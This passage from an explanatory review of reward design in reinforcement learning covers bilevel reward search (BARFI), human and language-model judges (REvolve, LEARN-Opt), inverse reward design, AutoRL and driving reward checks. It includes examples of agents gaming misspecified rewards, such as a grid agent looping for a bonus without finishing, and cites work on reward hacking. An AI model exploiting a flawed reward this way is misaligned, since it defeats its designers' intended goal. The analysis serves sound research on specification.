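The left factor is an ordinary policy gradient on the primary reward. To get the right factor, write Δ(θ, η) for the average update that the learning algorithm makes to a policy θ under the reward η. Where learning has settled, this update is zero:

Δ(θ̂, η) = 0

If η changes a little, θ̂ moves to a new place where the update is zero again. The direct effect of the change on Δ and the effect through the policy must therefore cancel:

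∂Δ/∂η + ∂Δ/∂θ · dθ̂/dη = 0

Solving for the unknown gives

dθ̂/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂η

The factor ∂Δ/∂η measures how strongly the change in reward pushes the policy, and ∂Δ/∂θ measures how strongly the learning algorithm pushes the policy back toward the endpoint when it moves away.

In the left-or-right example from earlier, the outer objective F is the agent's probability p of going right. Subtracting a penalty of 0.05θ² from the agent's expected training return, pη, keeps θ from growing without limit and makes the average update Δ = p(1 − p)η − 0.1θ. At η = 0, learning settles at θ = 0 and p = 0.5. There ∂Δ/∂η is 0.25 and ∂Δ/∂θ is −0.1, so dθ̂/dη = 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Multiplying by ∂F/∂θ̂ = 0.25 gives dF/dη = 0.625. The one-step method gave 0.0625 because it followed the policy for only one update. Both methods raise η here, but they can change a reward in opposite directions if it helps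 the agent early in training and traps it later.

Without the penalty on θ, the calculation fails. Any positive η would eventually drive p to 1, and any negative η would drive it to 0. The endpoint would therefore jump at η = 0 and be constant everywhere else, leaving no useful gradient. This problem is common because small changes to a reward often don't change the best policy. Gupta and colleagues suggest regularising the policy to smooth out these jumps.

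The formula requires the inverse of ∂Δ/∂θ, which for a neural network policy with 10,000 parameters is a matrix with 100 million entries. BARFI approximates the inverse with the first few terms of a series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …, and never stores the matrix. The endpoint in the formula is also approximate, because BARFI doesn't train each agent to the end. In the listed settings, it makes 15 policy updates between changes to the reward, starting from the previous policy and reusing recorded episodes.

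### A misleading bonus

In one of their tests, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and gets a primary reward of 100 for reaching the top right corner, which ends the episode. An auxiliary reward gives the agent 50 each time it enters the centre square. The agent can collect this bonus repeatedly, so although it looks like a reasonable hint because the centre lies on the way to the goal, an agent trained on the plain sum of the two rewards learned to loop around the centre without finishing. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, so entering the centre square reduced the agent's total reward, and the agent then learned to reach the goal.

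In another version of the grid, the auxiliary reward was wrong near the start, where it rewarded the agent for staying away from the goal, but correct near the end. BARFI learned to cancel it near the start. A single weight on the auxiliary reward couldn't have done this, which is why it helps to let η₃ vary from state to state.

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simple addition and potential-based shaping on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the best possible score is 500. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and it earns 1 for reaching the top and 0 otherwise. These are the average scores on the primary reward:

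| Auxiliary reward | BARFI | Simple addition | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, well aligned | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| CartPole, misaligned | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| MountainCar, well aligned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, partly aligned | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in every row. On CartPole, it scores slightly lower than simple addition when the hint is good and hundreds of points higher when the hint is bad. Someone who doesn't know how good their hints are would therefore prefer BARFI.

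The perfect score for potential-based shaping with misaligned hints is an accident. The well-aligned CartPole hint gives a reward of 5 when the agent's action matches that of a good hand-built controller and −1 when it doesn't, and the misaligned hint reverses the signs. Both hints depend on the action, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply. Gupta and colleagues used the shaping formula anyway, with the hint in place of the potential. After terms cancel, this leaves the original return minus the hint for the current action. With the well-aligned hint, a good action therefore loses 5 and a bad one gains 1. The misaligned hint has the opposite effect, so shaping with it encourages good actions.

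The zeros for MountainCar are more informative. The partly aligned hint there rewards speed, which depends only on the state, so it should leave the best policy unchanged. The agent still never got up the hill, because it couldn't find that policy.

These comparisons leave out an agent trained on the primary reward alone. Including one in CartPole would have shown how much BARFI gains from using hints and how much it gains from learning to ignore them. The experiments used about 15 to 16 CPU-years in total (one CPU-year is one processor thread running for a year), so correcting an outer objective and searching again can take a lot of computation even for small problems.

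### What BARFI takes for granted

The results are good evidence that a search can repair a designer's mistakes about how to do a task, but they are not evidence about mistakes in defining the task. Gupta and colleagues call an auxiliary reward misspecified if the best policy for r_p + r_aux may not be the best one for the primary reward, r_p, alone. By that definition the primary reward can't be wrong, and "aligned" means aligned with it. BARFI reduces training-reward error but assumes that outer-objective error is zero.

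The definition gives the wrong answer if the designer puts something important in the auxiliary reward. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot makes the amount of dirt removed the primary reward and the vase penalty an auxiliary reward. The best policy for the sum of the two rewards is B, and the best policy for dirt alone is C. The definition therefore counts the vase penalty as misspecified, and a successful search would switch it off.

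Something similar could happen in their largest experiment. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose usual reward combines forward movement with a small penalty for the force it applies at its joints. Gupta and colleagues made movement the primary reward and force the auxiliary one. With the usual penalty, all the methods learned to run. With a penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a variant of it made progress. This supports the claim that hand-set weights are fragile. But the owner of a real robot might care about energy use and joint wear, in which case the penalty belongs in the outer objective. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), on rewards for robots, treats such terms as soft objectives that the robot should keep minimising. A short outer objective is an advantage only if the terms the designer leaves out are just hints.

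More recent methods mostly refine the search and keep the same assumption. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) trains a second "teacher" agent to adjust the weights of auxiliary rewards as a robot learns. The teacher receives the earlier weights and the resulting rewards, and the primary reward stays in place. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses shaping terms by how well the trained agent scores in separate validation environments, which makes the outer objective more demanding but doesn't change who writes it.

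*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the matrix of second derivatives that BARFI has to approximate. It optimises shaping terms for an original reward "which we have no control over". It also states that either the training reward must have a unique best policy, or all its best policies must score equally on the outer objective. Otherwise the same reward could produce a good agent or a bad one, and the reward's outer score would be undefined.

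Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, study an outer search that has no access to the learner's reward and has to infer it from behaviour. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping produce the same best behaviour, so that behaviour isn't enough to distinguish them. But the two rewards imply different state values, and the outer gradient in this setting depends on those values, so inferring the wrong reward can send the outer search in the wrong direction. For rewards that are linear in known features, Kusaka and colleagues resolve this by observing the learner under several sets of environment dynamics. A designer who runs a reward search doesn't face this problem, because they already have the training reward. In the paper's method, too, a person supplies the outer objective.

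## Replacing the hand-written outer objective with human judges or language models

A third position is that nobody needs to write the outer objective, F, by hand. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that a search might have to run without a fitness function because success can be too vague or complex to express in numbers, or because measuring it during training can be too expensive, for example when human experts do the scoring. People can judge the trained agents instead, or a language model can work out what counts as success. Designers can also keep writing functions by hand, which the robot can treat as clues to the intended goal, U.

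### Human judges in REvolve

Hazra and colleagues' REvolve uses a language model to write candidate rewards, as Eureka does, but people do the scoring. An evaluator watches two 30- to 40-second videos of trained agents and picks the better one or declares a tie. The evaluator also ticks boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which need work.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns these choices into numbers. Every policy starts with a rating σ of 1500. When policies A and B meet, A's expected score is

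E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If one new policy beats another, the winner's rating rises to 1516 and the loser's falls to 1484. A policy rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains about 24 points, because its expected score was 0.24.

These ratings replace F. GPT-4 then either changes one component of a reward or combines components from two. Better-rated rewards are more likely to be chosen as starting points, and the prompt includes the ticked boxes. The search ran for seven generations of 16 rewards each. In every generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each, for a total of 1,400 comparisons.

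Hazra and colleagues tried this on a simulated car, a humanoid that had to run without falling and a five-fingered hand that had to open a door. They compared REvolve with a reward designed by experts and with a version of Eureka that also used human judges. They also ran an "Auto" version of both systems, in which a hand-written fitness formula replaced the judges. Afterwards, a fresh group of evaluators compared the best policies from each method:

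| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human judges | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The expert-designed reward came last on every task. In driving, REvolve's lead of 178 points over it corresponds to an expected score of about 74%, and its lead of 46 points over REvolve Auto to about 57%. (These percentages are rough, because ratings that all start at 1500 also depend on how many comparisons each policy went through. Training was so expensive that the researchers used only two random seeds.)

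Human judges improved both systems on all three tasks, but the improvement may come from better feedback to GPT-4 rather than from the judges' scoring. The judges also ticked boxes that GPT-4 could work from, whereas without judges it had only statistics on the reward's components.

Another result supports that explanation. Hazra and colleagues also scored every method on the hand-written formulas, and REvolve with human judges did best there too, even beating REvolve Auto, which used those scores to guide its search. For the humanoid, the formula is the average forward speed, or zero if the humanoid falls within 1,000 steps. If the judges had mainly corrected mistakes in the formula, the policies they liked would probably have scored lower on it. Instead, their feedback led to higher scores. This is good evidence that human feedback reduces training-reward error, but weak evidence about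 outer-objective error, because the judges' preferences mostly matched the formulas.

People also wrote down part of the goal. In the driving prompt, they told GPT-4 that the car should drive smoothly at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, stay near the centre of the road and not crash.

With human judges, the specification consists of their choices between videos. It can fail when a short clip leaves out a rare accident, or when the judges want something different from what the designer wants. Elo ratings are also relative, so if every cleaning robot in a generation breaks vases, one of them still comes first. Judging also takes time, which is why *R^2E* (2026) describes REvolve's human feedback as costly. Each of the 112 policies appears in about 25 of the 1,400 comparisons. Collecting that many judgments is feasible for a search of this size, but not for a gradient method that adjusts the reward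 thousands of times.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge far more cheaply than people. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025), a model that takes images and text evaluates recordings of the agent in place of people, and the paper reports a 32.25% improvement in average success rate on ten simulated robot tasks. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses a language model as the entire fitness function of an evolutionary search. It warns that such a judge's errors come from ambiguous wording and biases as well as chance. Averaging many judgements removes only the errors due to chance.

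Cardenoso and Caarls's *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which a language model writes the measure of success as well as the rewards. The user supplies a description of the system to be controlled, including its state variables and actions, and a one-sentence objective, such as making a simulated ant run forward as fast as possible. The model proposes a metric for success, translates it into code and writes a function that ranks candidate rewards by it. Together these form an *analyser*. LEARN-Opt builds three analysers, each with its own metric, and they vote on the best reward in every round. The model then writes variations on the winning reward.

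Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. They then trained new agents on every final reward with four random seeds that the search had not used. The table gives the best of the ten runs, followed by the average:

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka: best / average | LEARN-Opt: best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
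| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's best on three of the five tasks and the simulator's default reward on four. But the average run of either system did worse than the default on all five, and results varied a lot. On the ant task, LEARN-Opt's runs averaged 5.30 with a standard deviation of 2.50.

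Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times and keep the best result. However, they identified the best run using the hand-written metrics in the table. A user without such a metric must choose among the ten runs some other way, and a random choice would on average do worse than the default reward. The user could let the analysers choose again, but the scores for the best runs don't show how well that would work.

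The researchers also used their hand-written metrics to choose the number of analysers, by checking how often the vote picked the same winner as those metrics on 150 sets of results. They then tested a version of LEARN-Opt that searched with the hand-written metrics. This raised the ant's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter also improved considerably, but the cartpole's average got worse. So LEARN-Opt's self-made metrics made the search less reliable on some of these tasks, even though the objectives were simple.

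LEARN-Opt's clearest success appears to be the cabinet task, but its advantage there may come largely from a person having explained what success meant. The description it received defines the drawer as open when its position exceeds 0.35, which is almost exactly the hand-written metric. Eureka received source code instead, and Cardenoso and Caarls attribute its poor result to a gap between that code and the objective.

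In LEARN-Opt, the task description and the language model's interpretation of it specify the goal. This can help a designer who forgot about the vases, because the model could put a penalty for breaking them into the measure of success itself, where the search wouldn't discard it. But the model would have to guess the size of the penalty, and if the recorded variables don't include the vases, no analyser can count the broken ones.

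Voting between analysers helps only with mistakes they don't share. Suppose each analyser picks the right winner 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. In Cardenoso and Caarls's test, using more than three analysers made no significant difference, which fits with shared mistakes but doesn't prove them.

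Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found that language models can agree with each other much more than people do when judging whether a source article supports a summary of it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of cases, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet a smaller model trained on human judgements of this kind matched the human ratings better, with a correlation of 0.59 against at most 0.50 for the general-purpose models. Judging summaries is very different from judging robot behaviour, and the smaller model had an advantage because it was trained on similar data. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among language models as a sign that they are right.

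### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the hand-written reward function but treats it as evidence about the intended goal, to be interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. The optimal reward problem assumes a limited agent and a designer who knows the goal, whereas this paper assumes an agent that plans well and a designer who makes mistakes.

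In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later has to cross a landscape with lava and optimizes her reward as written, it drives straight through the lava.

Let w̃ be the weights in the written reward, w\* the weights in the intended goal, and M̃ the training environment. A trajectory ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its value under weights w is w·φ(ξ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as

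P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

The expectation is over the trajectories a robot would follow in M̃ if it planned with w̃. So the designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment serves the intended goal. β measures how good the designer is at writing such rewards, and at β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random.

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible goal:

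P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has written a reward. M̃ contains no lava, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it are equally likely to write Alice's reward. Her reward therefore doesn't change the relative probability of these two goals.

In the cleaning robot example, the training environment determines whether the designer's choice of reward function affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose β = 0.5 and there are two equally likely goals, dirt alone or dirt minus ten per broken vase, either of which the designer can write down. In a room with vases, writing "dirt only" produces policy C, worth 10 to a designer who cares only about dirt and 0 to one who wants the vases intact. Writing the vase penalty produces policy B, worth 8 to both. In a room without vases, both reward functions produce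 the same behaviour.

| Intended goal | Chance of writing "dirt only" in a room with vases | In a room without vases |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt only | e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Dirt − 10 × vases | e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁴) = 0.018 | 0.5 |

If the designer writes "dirt only" for a room without vases, each goal keeps its 50% probability, so the robot has good reason to be careful when it first encounters a vase. If the room has vases, the probability that the designer cares only about dirt rises to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.018), or about 98%.

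The robot also needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, it samples several goals from the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the written reward) and chooses the trajectory with the best worst-case score. Suppose a route through lava takes 5 steps and a detour takes 9. Every goal subtracts 1 per step, and one sampled goal also subtracts 100 for entering lava. The worst case is −105 for the lava route and −9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If it instead averaged over goals and gave that goal a probability of 1%, the lava route would score −6 and the robot would take it.

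In the grid-world tests, robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The inference helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers of raw sensor data per cell. Every method did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so these tests don't show whether real designers make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

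The specification now includes the prior, the model of how designers err, and a record of the environments they considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the prior has to include a goal close to the true one, and that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They call their model of designer error relatively simple. In the vase example, if the designer's test room contained a vase that nobody noticed, the robot would end up 98% sure of the wrong goal.

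### Asking the designer about new environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of inference to decide what to ask the designer next. The system looks for an environment in which the designer's response would reveal the most about the intended goal. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward. For a candidate environment M, the expected information gain is

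f(M) = H(now) − E[H(after the designer's reward for M)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. In the cleaning example, another room without vases would leave the uncertainty at 1 bit, so its gain is 0. A room with vases would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.53 bits on average, a gain of 0.47, so the system would propose that room.

The designer then no longer has to remember vases unprompted, but somebody still has to include rooms with vases among the candidate environments, and the possible goals must include one that penalises breaking vases. Designers can add features later, but He and Dragan say their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet after deployment.

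The method was tested with simulated designers on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. It found good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or picking those with the most nearby traffic and obstacles. In one revealing environment, the robot car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They compared the results using seven criteria they wrote for bad driving, such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the method's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. The evaluation therefore depended on hand-written criteria, even though the search never used them.

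### The regress argument

Critics can reply with the *regress argument*, which holds that none of this removes the specification problem. If a hand-written outer objective needs checking against the intended goal, so does whatever replaces it. A language model's metrics need checking, and so does whatever checks them.

Cardenoso and Caarls judged the metrics LEARN-Opt generated against hand-written ones, which rested on their own view of what each task required. People therefore still decided what counted as success, but one step further from the search than in Eureka. Gehrmann argues more generally that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, because both give an output a score that should match human judgement. On that view, replacing a formula with a language model produces another metric that needs testing.

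In REvolve, human judges' choices score the policies directly, so nobody had to write down the standard behind those choices. Hazra and colleagues checked the result with more judges. Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, but only because designers tend to choose functions that produce behaviour they like. Assisted reward design makes this explicit by showing designers the behaviour and asking them to revise the function.

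The regress ends, usually with a person who looks at what an agent did and accepts or rejects it. The goal still has to be specified, but the risk of specifying the wrong one may shrink if judging behaviour is easier than writing a formula for it.

There is some evidence that it is. In He and Dragan's study, experts gave poor ratings to some trajectories that passed all seven hand-written criteria, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating passes all seven as well. The people who wrote the criteria knew the task well, yet the list missed things that experts recognised when they saw them. (He and Dragan picked out these examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.)

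Hazra and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but less directly. A system has an advantage when the final test uses the same measure as its search, whether that is human judges or the hand-written formulas. REvolve with human judges won on both tests. This shows that people can guide a search well without writing a formula, at least for tasks where half a minute of video shows most of what matters.

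Judges can react only to what appears in the clip, while a formula can check every second of 100,000 test runs, including joint forces and energy use that no video shows. Neither study measured how often judges approved behaviour that the designer would have rejected after seeing the whole record. Replacing the formula with judges would reduce the risk only if that error rate were lower than the one for hand-written objectives.

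## Whether outer objectives are simpler and easier to check

Defenders of reward search say that an outer objective is shorter than a training reward and easier to check. They conflate three properties. An objective is *short* if the designer has few terms and weights to choose. It is *easy to check* if finding out how well an agent meets it takes little work. It is *faithful* if it ranks the agent the designer would want above the others the search can reach.

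An objective can easily have the first two properties and lack the third. The cleaning robot's owner could measure dirt removed by weighing the dust bag, but that measure is unfaithful once the robot can learn to clean fast and break a vase. REvolve used human judges, so nobody had to write a formula, but judging the agents took a lot of work.

"Easier to check" is also ambiguous. We can check an agent against the outer objective, for example by counting how many chess games it wins. We can also check the outer objective against the intended goal, by asking whether winning is all the designer wants. The first check can be trivial when the second is hard, and only the second can reveal an error in the outer objective.

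A short objective can still be faithful. The missing vase term did no harm as long as the cleaning robot couldn't learn the fast policy, so a designer can't judge faithfulness from the formula for F alone.

### Simple objectives in AutoRL

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) provides the most direct test of short objectives. It uses four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. In three of them, an ant, a two-legged walker and a humanoid have to travel, and in the fourth, a humanoid has to stand up. Each task comes with a standard hand-tuned reward, which adds up an achievement term (speed or height), a penalty for control effort, a bonus for staying alive and, except for the walker, a penalty for impacts.

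Their system, AutoRL, keeps these terms and searches for better weights. It trains up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, and uses the scores of finished agents to choose weights for the next ones. The researchers ran it with two common learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and two kinds of outer objective. One was the standard return, the total of the standard reward with its hand-set weights. The other was a simple task objective, either distance travelled or height reached.

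They compared AutoRL with an equally large search that kept the standard reward and varied learning settings such as the learning rate. Measured by the task objectives, AutoRL did better on all four tasks with SAC and on two of the four with PPO. Its biggest gain was 489%, for the travelling humanoid with SAC, where its agent went almost six times as far. This is strong evidence that searching over rewards can improve performance. It does little to show whether distance is a good objective, because both methods were measured by distance.

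Faust and colleagues compared the two outer objectives by scoring the agents from each search on the objective that search had not used. With both algorithms, the humanoids from the distance search travelled farther than all others, including those from the search for the standard return. On the other tasks, the two objectives gave comparable results. Searches for the standard return produced higher standard returns in 13 of 16 conditions, but Faust and colleagues judged the gap small enough to conclude that simple objectives produce good policies with less engineering.

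That conclusion supports the case for reward search, since a designer could replace several hand-set weights with one measurement and lose little. But people had already chosen the terms the search could weight, so the candidate rewards contained earlier designers' ideas about how a body should move. This is partly why the distance objective was short.

The videos also showed differences that the scores did not reflect. In the standing-up task with SAC, only the humanoid from the standard-return search fully stood, but it then fell over and got up again in a loop. The humanoid from the height search rose to just above kneeling and stayed there. Neither did what most people would mean by standing up, and someone might prefer either one depending on whether they cared more about the robot being stable or upright.

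An even shorter and more faithful objective for this task would be whether the humanoid reached its standing height of about 1.4 metres. Faust and colleagues considered this and rejected it because too few agents got that high. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A pass-or-fail objective would have scored all of them as failures, so the search could not have ranked them. The outer objective therefore also had to provide some guidance, though to the search rather than to the agent, and this pushed the researchers towards a measure that gave credit for kneeling.

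In earlier work on robot navigation, the same group successfully used a pass-or-fail objective based on whether the agent reached a goal. Some goals were close enough that even poor agents sometimes reached them.

### Hints and preferences

Adding terms to a reward can speed up learning, but Faust and colleagues point to a second purpose, which is to discourage undesirable ways of succeeding. A humanoid rewarded only for travelling might flail its arms or roll along the ground. A penalty on control effort, like the force penalty in BARFI's HalfCheetah experiment, can therefore be a hint that speeds up learning, a preference about how the task is done, or both. Leaving it out makes the outer objective shorter, but also less faithful if someone cares how the robot moves or how much energy it uses.

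The weights that AutoRL found show how such a term can drift. In five of the eight combinations of task and algorithm, the ratio of the weight on control effort to the weight on achievement was lower when the search optimized distance or height rather than the standard return. For the walker with PPO, it fell from 2.6 to 0.07. In the other three combinations it was higher, and for the travelling humanoid with PPO it rose from 0.8 to 2.5. Each ratio comes from a single set of weights, so chance may explain much of the variation. But an outer objective that ignores effort does nothing to keep the penalty near the value an owner would choose.

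Researchers also disagree about what the goal is in these tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) treated energy efficiency as the true objective for MuJoCo tasks, including the ant and the walker, while another group chose distance for the same simulated bodies. The study's five experts proposed objectives independently for each of its environments, then needed three rounds of discussion to agree. Both distance and energy efficiency can be stated in a few words, but nothing in the simulator shows which is the right objective.

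### Driving

Driving is a harder case because its goals conflict and affect many people. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, and developed eight simple checks for flaws.

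One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Anyone would prefer the second, so a reward function fails the check if it gives the first a higher total.

Another check asks how much risk the reward function accepts. Suppose the car will complete its trip with probability p and otherwise crash halfway. The value of p at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked satisfies

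G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. If staying parked earns 0, success earns 100 and a crash costs 100, then p is 0.5. On 10-kilometre trips, that means accepting one crash for every 15 kilometres driven: one full trip for each half trip that ends in a crash. A designer who would accept only one crash per 100,000 kilometres would have to set the cost of a crash at about a million.

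| Check | Publications assessed | Publications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | 19 | 13, and arguably 2 more |
| Does crashing halfway earn more than staying parked? | 9 | 7 |
| Does the reward accept more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would cause? | 9 | 9 |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | 8 | 8 |

Even the most cautious reward function would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers of that age in the United States. (One of the nine publications presented its task as a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

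Most of these functions were training rewards, so their flaws don't all count against outer objectives. Separating F from r would deal with the hints in the first row. For example, a penalty for changing lanes may steady an inexperienced agent, but it discourages a good driver from moving away from an erratic one. In a reward search, the penalty could be part of r, and the search could drop it if it hurt performance on F.

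Separating F from r might help with crashes too. Some designers may keep the crash penalty low because an agent that can't yet drive would respond to a realistic penalty by never setting off. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training. With a reward search, F can instead include the full penalty from the start while the agent learns from a more lenient reward. Someone still has to decide how bad a crash is, though, because a search over r can't determine that.

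What to include in F is harder still. Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter in a drive:

- progress towards the destination
- time
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
- effects on everyone else

California requires companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system switches off or a safety driver takes over. The state also requires a report on every collision, from which people sometimes calculate miles per collision. Both measures are simple to define and use events that anyone can count, but each covers only two of the eight items. They can also move in opposite directions. If safety drivers intervene less readily, the car may go further between disengagements but crash more often.

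Even a single item in an objective can be misspecified. Suppose progress is measured as the share of the route a car covers, so a complete trip scores 1. A car that always stops halfway then averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, as would most commuters. They also decided against only counting arrivals, because passengers care where the car leaves them if it doesn't reach their destination.

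The items are hard to combine because they come in different units. One proposal by Knox and colleagues is to express everything in money, and they were surprised by how often a conversion already existed. In 2020, for instance, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a statistical death at $11.6 million. Published figures like this make an objective easier for outsiders to challenge, though they don't make it short.

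The results on parked cars support both sides of the dispute. A comparison of two imaginary trips, which takes a few minutes of arithmetic, exposed a dangerous flaw in seven of nine published reward functions. Objectives can therefore be easier to check than to write. But those seven functions had passed peer review, so people may not carry out a check even when it is easy. Passing the check also proves little about how closely a function matches the interests of the people it affects, and Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure that.

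### Experts who already know the objective

A comparison of outer objectives with training rewards should also consider how often people get the rewards wrong. The survey by Booth and colleagues found that most practitioners design rewards by trial and error, and the same paper includes an experiment on how well this works. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour each to train an agent on a version of Hungry-Thirsty. They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers in the reward. The researchers told them the true measure, the number of steps out of 200 that the agent spent without hunger, and offered a bonus for the ten best agents.

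Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well on the true measure as any policy could. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners. The researchers required a reward to work in every layout, and by that standard 53% of the participants had written a reward for the wrong task.

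One of the failed reward functions gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy for that reward was to stay hungry and keep drinking. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each state was without considering how rewards would add up over time, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Participants could have avoided this by using the true measure as the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of them added hints anyway. In a separate comparison of 107 rewards that participants wrote, the true measure performed best for two of the four algorithms the researchers tested.

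Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward suits one learning algorithm but does badly with others. They studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, retraining agents on all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one discarded reward did clearly better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training and submitted one that produced about 1,000. The test didn't use the participants' own algorithms, so the 15 may include people whose final choice was simply poor.

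Changing a learner's settings can change how training rewards rank. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning agents did with them, the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 barely correlated with the ranking at 0.8 (0.07, where 1 means identical). A designer therefore has to fit the training reward to the details of the learner. The outer objective stayed the same throughout, because what counts as eating doesn't depend on the discount factor.

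This is good evidence for one part of the case for reward search, that even trained people often write bad training rewards when the outer objective is short, correct and in front of them. But the participants never had to write the outer objective, F, so there is no error rate for F to compare with the 53%. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the true measure is often a challenge in itself.

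### Pass-or-fail tests for code

Software tests can give the wrong result, even though they seem to make outer objectives unusually easy to check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and running them takes little compute. Two audits by OpenAI show how often such tests can be wrong about a solution. The audits covered benchmarks that measure AI models, not objectives for a reward search, but a designer could use the same kind of test for either purpose.

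SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code to fix the problem. Its solution counts if it passes two hidden sets of tests, one for the reported problem and one to check that everything else still works. Because some of the tests were faulty, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

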